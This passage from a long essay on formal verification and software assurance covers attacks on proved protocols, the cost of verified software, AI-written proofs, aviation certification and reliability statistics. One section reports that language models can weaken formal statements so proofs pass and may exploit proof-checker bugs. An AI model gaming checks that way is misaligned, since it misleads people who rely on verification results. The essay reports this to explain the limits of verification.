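In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol using FDR* (1996), Lowe showed that a model checker finds this attack automatically. The repair adds B's name to the second message, making it {n, m, B}ᴬ. If the attack is tried again, A expects E's name, sees B's and stops. The model checker found no attack on the repaired version, but it examined only a small system with one A and one B. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one.

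### TLS before and after 2018

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. In *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (2016), Kenneth Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe describe how all versions up to 1.2 were developed in a cycle where engineers released a version, researchers attacked it, and the engineers patched it. In 2009, for instance, researchers found that an attacker could open a connection to a server, send the beginning of a request, and then attach a victim's connection to it, so that the server would treat the attacker's text and the victim's as one request. An extension to the standard fixed this in 2010. In 2014 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues got around the fix by combining three connections in a row, two of which had the same keys. By then other researchers had published proofs for the main part of TLS 1.2, but these proofs covered one kind of connection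 at a time, and the attack depended on how several kinds interact.

The TLS 1.3 working group asked researchers to analyse its drafts before the protocol's release, and published 28 drafts between 2014 and 2018. Cas Cremers and colleagues modelled the tenth in Tamarin, a proof tool for protocols, and proved its main security properties. They then added a planned feature that let a server ask a client to identify itself later in the connection. Tamarin could not complete the proof, and the researchers found an attack, described in *Automated Analysis and Verification of TLS 1.3* (2016). When a client connects to the attacker's server and signs a message to identify itself, the attacker can use that signature to pose as the client at another server. As in Lowe's attack, the victim's message did not make clear whom it was meant for. The working group corrected the design, so the flaw never reached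 users.

The proofs for TLS 1.3 also had a gap. Two machines can authenticate each other without certificates by using a secret key they already share. In *Selfie* (2019), Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron showed that an attacker can send a machine's opening message back to it. If the machine accepts connections as well as making them, it connects to itself but identifies the other end as its partner. The proofs had assumed that this could not happen. The attack requires an unusual setup, and users can prevent it by keeping a separate key for each direction.

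TLS 1.3 has had a much better security record than its predecessors. Proof is part of the reason, but the working group also removed many old features that had caused trouble, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from proof.

### How attackers broke a proved Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2 protected most Wi-Fi networks for over a decade. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, which both use to calculate a fresh session key. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), Changhua He and colleagues proved that only the two sides learn the key and that each is really communicating with the other.

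*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, 2017) describes an attack on Wi-Fi's four-message handshake. A device installs the session key when it receives the third message, then confirms with the fourth. If the fourth message is lost, the access point resends the third. The standard had the device reinstall the same key and reset its packet counter to the starting value. An attacker could cause this at will by blocking the fourth message.

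The reset is dangerous because WPA2 combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the packet's number. If two packets p and q use the same stream s, the attacker sees p ⊕ s and q ⊕ s, where ⊕ means that two bits give 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Combining these removes the secret stream:

(p ⊕ s) ⊕ (q ⊕ s) = p ⊕ q

An attacker who can guess the contents of one packet, which is often easy, can then read the other. Android 6 devices were even more vulnerable. They erased the key from memory after first installing it, so the second time they installed a key of all zeros.

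Both properties that He and colleagues had proved still hold under the attack, since the attacker never learns the session key and both sides are still connected to the right partner. But their model ended when the two sides agreed on a key, so it did not cover when a device installs that key. Vendors fixed the problem by making devices ignore requests to install a key they already use. In 2020 Cremers and colleagues published a new model that includes key installation and packet counters, and used it to prove the corrected protocol secure against such attacks.

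### Sixteen faults in three proved systems

Protocol proofs usually cover an abstract description of the messages, and programmers then have to write code that matches it. Researchers have also proved the code of some protocols, including those that keep identical copies of data on several servers even if some of them crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with proved code, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All were research prototypes with between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code and proofs. The team read the source code, deliberately disrupted the network and the file system, and checked each system for faults they had found in another.

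They found 16 faults:

| Where the faults were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool accepts an incorrect program because of an incompatible library |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification does not rule out carrying out the same request twice |
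| The proved protocols | 0 | |

In Verdi, a client could put a line break and a second command into the name of a data item. The server would run the hidden command too, and later requests returned the wrong data. Chapar's proofs assumed that the network delivers every message exactly once, but its connecting code used UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A single lost packet meant that some clients would never see the update it contained, and a duplicated one could cause an old value to overwrite a newer one.

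The empty last row is the strongest result in favour of proof. The researchers looked specifically for protocol faults, which are common even in mature distributed systems without proofs, and found none in a study that took more than eight months. They caution that three systems and 16 faults are a small sample. They also concentrated on source code and specifications, so the study may undercount faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system.

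The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools totalled only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base, so thorough testing was practical. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these parts alone, and it detected 13 of the 16 faults.

The same kind of fault still occurs in newer proved software. The article *who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a program for compressed files with proofs for its compression and decompression. The article describes a specially made 156-byte ZIP file that is falsely listed as containing several exabytes of data. The program tries to reserve that much memory and crashes, because nobody had verified the part that reads the file's header.

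### What seL4 and other proved software cost

An operating-system kernel controls which programs can use a computer's memory and devices, so a fault in it can expose everything else. The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved by refinement that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows, using a detailed executable model as an intermediate stage. They found 144 faults in the C code that earlier testing had missed. Later work proved that the kernel keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission, and extended the guarantee to the compiled machine code for some processors. The proofs assume that the hardware works as its manual describes, and they don't cover what a program might learn from how long operations take.

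Huang and colleagues list the size and effort of the systems in their survey. A few of them show how much the cost varies:

| System | What the proofs cover | Thousand lines of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, operating-system kernel | Functional correctness, security | More than 10 | 31.2 |
| HACL*, cryptographic library | Functional correctness, security, memory safety | 31 | Less than 1 |
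| Control system for Dutch road tunnels | Safety and liveness | 37 | 8 |
| iFACTS, British air traffic control | Functional correctness, memory safety, no run-time errors | 250 | More than 50 |
| Sizewell B, protection software for a British nuclear reactor | Functional correctness | 150 | 250 |

"Functional correctness" means that a program computes what its specification says, while "memory safety" means only that it never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use.

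The figures are only roughly comparable, because the projects proved different things and counted lines and hours differently. Still, some of the differences have clear causes. Cryptographic functions have short, exact mathematical definitions, and HACL*'s tools find most of the proof steps automatically. Almost any part of a kernel can affect the rest, and people wrote most of seL4's proofs by hand. At Sizewell B, analysts had to verify software that another company had already written, which made it the most labor-intensive project in the table.

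The seL4 team spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the kernel, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites the tenfold figure to explain why so few programmers use proofs. Much of this work has to be redone when the program changes, because the proofs have to change with it.

### AI and the price of a proof

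A small program can check a proof even if the tool that wrote it is unreliable. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof they produce. Langley adds that nobody needs to read or like the proof, as long as the statement it proves is the right one.

The largest demonstration so far came in October 2026, when Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented joint work with Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or mutated inputs and watching for crashes. Each library comes with one or more small test programs that pass the inputs to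 its functions.

Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected results of fuzz tests into mathematical statements. A fuzz test shows that a program did not crash on the inputs tried, while the corresponding proof shows that it exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 test programs with such a proof. An assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code, for instance that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. If a test contains no assertions, its proof does not show whether the library gives the right answer, so an image decoder that turned every picture black could pass.

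The work took a few weeks, and the Rocq proof checker accepted the proofs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their total length as 180 million lines. That is about a thousand times the length of the original seL4 proof, although the properties are far simpler. Claude also found and patched faults that years of testing had missed, so some of the proofs apply to the repaired code, not the versions people had installed. Claude could not find proofs for some other test programs.

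The proofs apply to compiled programs, so they hold without having to trust the compiler or model the complicated rules of C. They still require a model of the machine, and Anthropic and Theorem chose RISC-V, a processor type with a small and regular set of instructions. In the model, each program runs in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a simplified version of Linux. Each program is a single file that includes all its libraries, including musl, a small version of the standard C library.

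Most people run the same libraries on Intel-compatible (x86) or ARM processors, with a larger standard library called glibc. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Theorem point this out themselves. A different compiler produces different machine code, and a different standard library can contain different faults, so the proofs do not carry over automatically. Leip reports that the function that checks whether two pieces of text are equal has 14 instructions in the musl version for RISC-V and 316 in the version that glibc selected on his team's x86 machine.

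His employer, the security company Zellic, and its partner V12 have nevertheless proved a security property of a complete x86 program that uses glibc. Their proof assumes one particular processor, that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. It also allows the program to crash while glibc starts, before the program's own code runs. The result is remarkable for a project that began in mid-September 2026, but it is narrower than the phrase "verified program" suggests.

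Google DeepMind has applied the same approach to a much more demanding specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol in machine code for ARM processors. One is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. Earlier proofs of such properties covered the protocol but left out the code. This proof connects the two, so it can rule out the kind of mismatch that made WPA2 and Chapar fail. It covers a small program that uses Signal's library for conversations between two people, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. It doesn't cover group chats or the rest of the library.

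### Specifications as the new bottleneck

The Signal proofs have about 6.5 million lines that nobody needs to read, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines are three times the length of seL4's C code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to writing specifications and models. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with that work, but the evidence they collect is convincing.

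A formal description of a program may not match the program. Researchers asked Claude to describe the behaviour of etcd, a widely used distributed database, in a formal language. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the protocol that etcd uses. The description passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd itself. Across leading language models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

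Other theorems are true but useless. In one test, researchers asked a language model to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model formalised it correctly except that it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study, 89.5 percent of an AI agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5 percent had the intended meaning. Training can make this worse, because weakening the statement is often the easiest way to get a proof accepted.

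Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that when a proof took years, researchers had good reason to choose a meaningful specification, and others examined it closely. Readers could therefore take "seL4 is verified" as a sign of quality. Keles thinks AI may have increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine. He wants people to replace that phrase with a statement of which properties they have proved and what the proof assumes.

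Keles's list of things to check includes the provers themselves. Bugs in Rocq that could let someone prove a contradiction seemed harmless because nobody was likely to trigger one by accident. A language model that tries millions of variations until the checker accepts one is more likely to find such a bug. Keles reports that people who publish new proofs in Lean, another proof language, now routinely run them through a separate tool to guard against this.

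The Anthropic and Theorem project avoided much of the specification problem because the developers of the 123 libraries had already written the fuzz tests, and "must not crash" means much the same for every program. More ambitious properties need more work. Tolmach and Klaus recommend using fixed rules, rather than a language model, to translate programs into mathematical models, then running each program and its model on the same inputs and comparing the results. This can reveal errors in the model, but somebody still has to decide what the program should do. Keles expects this to remain practical for components like databases, whose behaviour has a clear mathematical description, but considers it hopeless for user interfaces, where correctness depends on what people like and expect.

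## How is flight software approved, and what can testing alone show?

Aviation authorities have approved flight software for decades, based mostly on reviews and tests. The main guideline is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, a US standards organisation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, both accept it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as an acceptable way to show compliance with the regulations, but not the only one.

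### From hazards to software levels

The FAA approves software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, because many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between systems. The manufacturer therefore starts with the aircraft's functions, such as flight control or fuel management, and asks what could happen if each one stopped, worked wrongly or acted when it shouldn't. Losing a function is often the least dangerous of these. The worst possible effect determines how often the failure may occur and which level of DO-178C applies to the software. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the tolerable rates, and Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, count the objectives that the software has to satisfy at each level:

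| Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: greatly reduces safety margins or overloads the crew | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major: reduces safety margins less severely | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | No comparable limit | D | 26 |

The figure of 10⁻⁹, or one failure in a billion hours, comes from a rough calculation. Suppose a fleet of 100 aircraft flies 3,000 hours per aircraft a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. Suppose also that each aircraft has 100 potentially catastrophic failures, ten in each of ten systems. If no catastrophic failure is to be expected in the life of the fleet, each of the 100 may occur at most once in a billion hours. Many fleets are now far larger, but the authorities have kept the figure. They also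 require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

### Requirements, tests and coverage

Most of DO-178C's objectives concern correctness. Engineers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into detailed low-level requirements, and finally into code. They must be able to trace every piece of code to a requirement, and every requirement to the code and tests that cover it. Some objectives must be checked by someone other than the developer, and more of them require this at the higher levels. The FAA delegates much of its oversight to engineers whom it approves but the manufacturers employ. Rushby concedes that this looks like a conflict of interest, but notes that these engineers may know the system better than an outsider would.

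Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. For Level A, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take a rule that the spoilers on the wings may extend after landing if the pilot has armed them (A) and either the wheels carry weight (B) or they are spinning (C):

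A ∧ (B ∨ C)

There are eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Spoilers may extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The result changes each time. A decision with ten conditions typically needs 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024. Level B requires only that each decision come out both true and false, which tests 1 and 2 achieve. Code that left out C by mistake would pass those two tests but fail test 4.

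Rushby points out that MC/DC also exposes code that no requirement calls for and forces engineers to write detailed requirements, because tests based on requirements can exercise every condition in the code only if the requirements are just as detailed. But it can't reveal a condition missing from both the requirements and the code. If the spoiler rule should have had a fourth condition that everybody forgot, the four tests would still give full coverage. Cofer (2023) explains in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the measure is almost meaningless for neural networks, because full coverage is easy to reach and reveals no unintended behaviour.

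Tools also need approval if engineers rely on their output without checking it. The requirements are strictest for tools that could introduce an error into the software, such as the SCADE code generator, and lighter for tools that could only fail to detect one. Manufacturers rarely get compilers approved, which is one reason they have to test the compiled program so thoroughly.

### When a proof can replace a test

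DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets out when a mathematical analysis counts as evidence. According to Rushby, the method must be sound, and the model must allow for everything the software can do. Proofs can then replace many reviews, as well as the tests that compare code with its low-level requirements. Without those tests there is no coverage to measure, so manufacturers must show another way that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. If the proof is about source code, they must also show that compiling preserves the proved property. Some tests on the real flight computer are still compulsory.

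Airbus adopted such methods about ten years before DO-333 appeared. For part of the A380's software, its engineers wrote the low-level requirements as logical conditions and used a tool called Caveat to prove that the code met them. These proofs replaced unit tests. Airbus also used Astrée, a tool from the École normale supérieure in Paris that checks a whole program for run-time errors without running it. Such errors include dividing by zero, exceeding the largest number a variable can hold, and reading past the end of an array.

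Astrée calculates with ranges instead of single values. If a sensor reading x lies between 0 and 100, then x + 1 lies between 1 and 101, so dividing by x + 1 is safe for every possible reading. But ranges alone cause many false alarms. If x and y both lie between 0 and 10, the range of x − y includes zero, so the tool would warn about dividing by x − y even if the program ensured that x was always larger. Astrée therefore also tracks relations between variables and has special rules for the digital filters common in flight control. Bruno Blanchet and colleagues reported in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003) that such refinements reduced the alarms for one program from about 1,200 to 11.

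In November 2003, Astrée proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control program, which has 132,000 lines of C, contains no run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. The program suited the method well because flight-control code avoids features that are hard to analyse, such as allocating memory while running. The proof does not show that the program moves the control surfaces correctly, so other tests and reviews have to check that.

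### Three billion hours without a failure

None of these methods measures how often software fails, although the regulations set limits on exactly that. The direct way to find out is to run the software under realistic conditions and count the failures. Suppose it passes n independent trials without any. If it fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

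(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 passed trials, a tester can thus say with 95 percent confidence that the software fails in at most about 1 percent of cases. The rule applies to anything people test by random sampling, including AI models. For a continuously running system, hours take the place of trials, so showing with the same confidence that it has at most one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one unit, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

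In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units tested in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

They also showed that the usual ways of saving time do not help enough. Reliability growth models predict how reliable a program will become as testers find and repair its faults. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and the last would take 340,000 years to appear. Testers find the frequent faults early, so the remaining ones are rare.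 A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers would need a long failure-free run afterwards to trust it.

Running the tests faster than real time helps only when inputs are rare. A system that receives one input a day could be tested in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second, but flight controls process ten or more inputs every second.

Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a vote among their outputs. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a thousand, all three would fail together on one in a billion. But in experiments, versions failed together far more often than independence would imply. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail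 on it too. Measuring how often the versions fail together would take as long as testing a single program as reliable as the combined system.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a failure-free run justifies. Suppose software fails at an unknown but constant rate λ, so that it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), and an observer starts with no preference for any value of λ. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer gives each rate a weight of e^(−λt₀), the chance that software with this rate would have lasted so long. Averaging over all rates gives the probability of surviving another t hours:

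t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For t = t₀ this probability is one half, so someone who has seen 1,000 hours without a failure should assign a 50% chance to another 1,000. They should assign a chance of about one in a million to another billion. More optimistic conclusions need strong beliefs from another source. An observer who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that the software will probably run for a million hours without a failure must have believed nearly as much before the test.

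A manufacturer's earlier successes give little support to such a belief. If all n systems built with a development method have succeeded, the same kind of calculation gives the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. After ten successes that is 92 percent, assuming the new system is just like the old ones.

Statistical testing works well for more modest targets. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, considers it feasible down to a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴, and engineers have used it for a nuclear reactor's protection system, which acts only when something has gone wrong. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that probability takes 30,000 realistic demands without a failure. The simple formulas assume the trials are independent, but Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability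 Assessments*, derive cautious bounds that allow for doubts about independence.

Cheaper computers have also made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in their twenty-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that with such long tests the main doubt is whether the test equipment is trustworthy and recognises every wrong answer.

### The chance that software has no faults

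Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had yet attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also made flying much safer. Warning systems that depend on it had largely eliminated accidents in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, which had previously caused half of all aviation deaths.

The approval process does not explain this record. Under DO-178B, the previous version of the guideline, Level B had eight more objectives than Level C, and Level A added only MC/DC. Rushby asked in 2009 how eight extra objectives could reduce the expected failure rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, and how MC/DC could reduce it to 10⁻⁹. A draft of DO-178B stated that no available method could estimate such probabilities with enough confidence. *Design for Validation* reports that when Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, Brian Perry, its head of avionics,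 admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software.

Part of the explanation may lie outside DO-178. Rushby mentions thorough accident investigations, slow changes in aircraft design and a few experienced manufacturers. But he also supports an answer that Littlewood and others developed, including Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*. They propose that extra checking makes it more likely that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfection is more than correctness, because it also requires that the requirements were the right ones. Perfect software never fails, so for a given flight

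P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and demand tests to keep the second factor small. Aircraft regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely entirely on the first. The advantage of their approach appears over long periods. If software is fault-free with probability p, and otherwise fails with probability q on each flight, it survives n flights with probability

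p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but p stays the same. If p is 0.9, the software has at least a 90 percent chance of completing even a billion flights without failure. No feasible test could justify that much confidence by itself.

Few passengers would accept a 10 percent chance of software that fails on one flight in a hundred, so we still need some evidence about q. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how to combine the two kinds of evidence without guessing q. If q were large, the software would probably have failed already, and if it were tiny, it would hardly matter. The worst case is a value in between, which can be calculated. If a fleet of cars has run for a year without a failure, and its software had a prior probability of one half of being fault-free, the chance of another year without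 failure is at least 80 percent. An observer starting from near ignorance could claim only 50 percent.

This also suggests why authorities can approve an aircraft after only about a thousand test flights. Rushby and colleagues argue that those flights need to support confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft of the type are in service. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger. Their model fits how aviation works, but under it part of the evidence comes from flights that already carry passengers.

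The weak point is the value of p, because nobody can observe perfection. A program that has run for decades may still contain a fault that nothing has triggered. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating such programs as almost fault-free, with a failure probability too small to affect the prediction much. Expert opinion cannot easily replace data. Weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well because they soon find out whether they were right, but software experts see few products and rarely learn how reliable they were.

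Rushby doubts that Level A software achieves a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Several incidents involved faulty software that had flown for far less than a billion hours, so he puts the overall rate at around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. If extensive testing of whole aircraft keeps the chance of failure in imperfect software below 10⁻³, the chance that Level A software is imperfect may be about 10⁻⁴. That would still be very good, but these are rough estimates.

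Other critics object to the use of probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect think failure probabilities for design faults dangerously tempt people to delude themselves. Others have used the 1993 results to defend DO-178B, arguing that approval should not depend on a demonstration nobody can give. Littlewood and Strigini reply that any dispute over which practices best prevent accidents is also about probabilities. Ladkin (2005) would give up claims of ultra-low failure rates. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least some cases, and miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try.

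Better data could settle some of this. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that met a given set of objectives and estimate how many would ever fail because of a fault the objectives should have prevented. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody recorded how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. A proposed British reactor's protection system was supposed to fail on at most one in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than Sizewell B's.

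### The Boeing 737 MAX

Rushby found that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements, and none from programming errors. Wrong requirements led to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. MCAS took this angle from a single sensor. On Lion Air flight 610, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times before the pilots lost control. A false sensor reading also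 triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

The software did what its requirements specified. The mistake was in the hazard analysis, where Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The Indonesian investigators concluded in their 2019 report that this assumption led Boeing to consider a single sensor appropriate, and that the design met all certification requirements.

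The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of the assumption reproduced only the tail movement. A faulty sensor also sets off a stall warning and makes the speed and altitude displays disagree, so the real crews faced several alarms at once. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on each tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel convened by the FAA found that the documents Boeing submitted did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

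After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. A catastrophic failure is supposed to be so unlikely that nobody expects even one. More test coverage or a proof of the code would not have helped, because the code was correct but not perfect by Rushby's definition, and would have passed.

The repaired MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too large, and never so strongly that the pilots can't counter it with the control column. Rushby had recommended using formal methods on the requirements for whole systems, before anyone writes software. A model checker could have shown that one false reading could make the original MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, if somebody had thought to check for that. Boeing could have found out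 whether pilots would react in time only by testing crews under realistic conditions.

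## What changes when a system is trained instead of written?

Training a neural network is also an automatic search for a system that meets a goal, so it resembles synthesis. A synthesis tool searches for a system f such that

f(x) meets the specification for every input x

Training searches for weights θ that minimise

(1/n) × [error(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + error(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training examples, and y₁ to yₙ are the outputs people want for them. Training uses this list of n answers in place of a specification, and measures an average over the n examples instead of requiring the system to be correct on every input.

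Suppose an engineer trains a network to imitate a good arbiter, and it agrees with the arbiter in 99.9 percent of steps. That would be excellent for many uses of machine learning, but on a bus that needs ten million grants a second, it means 10,000 wrong decisions a second, some of which may be double grants. The engineer can add a penalty for double grants to the training error, but the penalty is averaged with the other errors, so the weights with the lowest total error may still produce a few double grants.

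Training also produces no proof that the system meets its requirements, and it never returns "unrealizable" when no system could meet them. A coffee machine trained on examples of the two conflicting requirements would sometimes break one and sometimes the other, and the engineer might never notice the conflict.

People accept these drawbacks because training works for tasks that nobody knows how to specify.

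### Examples in place of a specification

Engineers can write "keep the two aircraft at least 500 feet apart vertically" as |h₁ − h₂| ≥ 500, where h₁ and h₂ are the altitudes in feet, and check it with two altitude readings. No comparable formula exists for "recognise a pedestrian". It would have to cover every array of pixel values that shows a person on foot, including people in costumes or half hidden by umbrellas, and exclude all others. But people can judge nearly every picture correctly, so they can supply labelled examples instead. For "be harmless", even labelling is difficult. A question about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas may come from a worried parent or a poisoner, and two people may well label the same reply differently.

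A system can lack whatever its designers did not think of. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The design did not allow for pedestrians outside crossings. Training data can have similar gaps, which are harder to spot among millions of pictures than in a written list of requirements.

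Machine-learning components "are specified by their training data", according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Most machine-learning research starts from data already collected. Safety engineers would first have to write requirements for the data, then collect examples that meet them. The report recommends combining the two approaches by measuring how the collected data vary and analysing how conditions in use could vary.

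### What the older methods relied on

Intel could verify multiplication and division in steps because each part of the circuit had its own job. Neurons in a trained network often lack such separate roles. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It is hard to imagine a useful specification for that neuron alone.

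Tracing requirements to code fails at the same point. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) attributes this to a network being "learned, rather than designed". The weights take the place of the most detailed requirements, and nobody can say which general requirement a particular weight serves. The program that does the network's arithmetic is still ordinary software, so engineers can apply DO-178C to it or compile it with CompCert. Doing so shows that the computer calculates the network's output correctly, but that output may still be wrong.

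Code coverage becomes almost meaningless, as Cofer pointed out. In the small control network with two layers of 50 neurons, the only decisions are whether each neuron outputs zero, and a few tests may be enough to make every neuron output zero at least once and a nonzero value at least once. But the first layer alone can divide the space of its five inputs into as many as 2,369,936 regions, each with a different set of active neurons, and those tests reach only a few of them.

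Engineers can measure coverage of the conditions of use instead, but the amount of test data needed grows quickly. Suppose a camera system must work in every combination of six conditions, such as weather and time of day, and each condition has five settings. That makes 15,625 combinations. By the 3/n rule, to show an error rate below about 1 percent in each combination, the system must process 300 images without a mistake, or about 4.7 million images in all.

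Test results and proofs also apply to only one version of a system. A programmer who corrects a line of code can often work out which other parts depend on it. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so fixing one fault may introduce another anywhere. The FAA expects manufacturers to show that every new version is safe, which limits how often they can update.

Statistical testing carries over best, because it does not depend on how the system works inside. But the test inputs still have to resemble those the system will meet in use. According to the National Academies, traditional machine learning assumes that inputs always come from the same distribution, and its algorithms break down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications". A new camera or an unusually snowy winter may change the inputs enough to cause this.

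Flight software may also owe part of its safety record to a good chance of having no faults, as Littlewood, Rushby and others argue. An image classifier with a measured error rate certainly has faults. If its errors cause a failure on one flight in 10,000, it has a 37 percent chance of completing 10,000 flights without a failure, and practically no chance of completing 100,000. Other parts of the aircraft therefore have to catch its errors.

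### Equal scores, different behaviour

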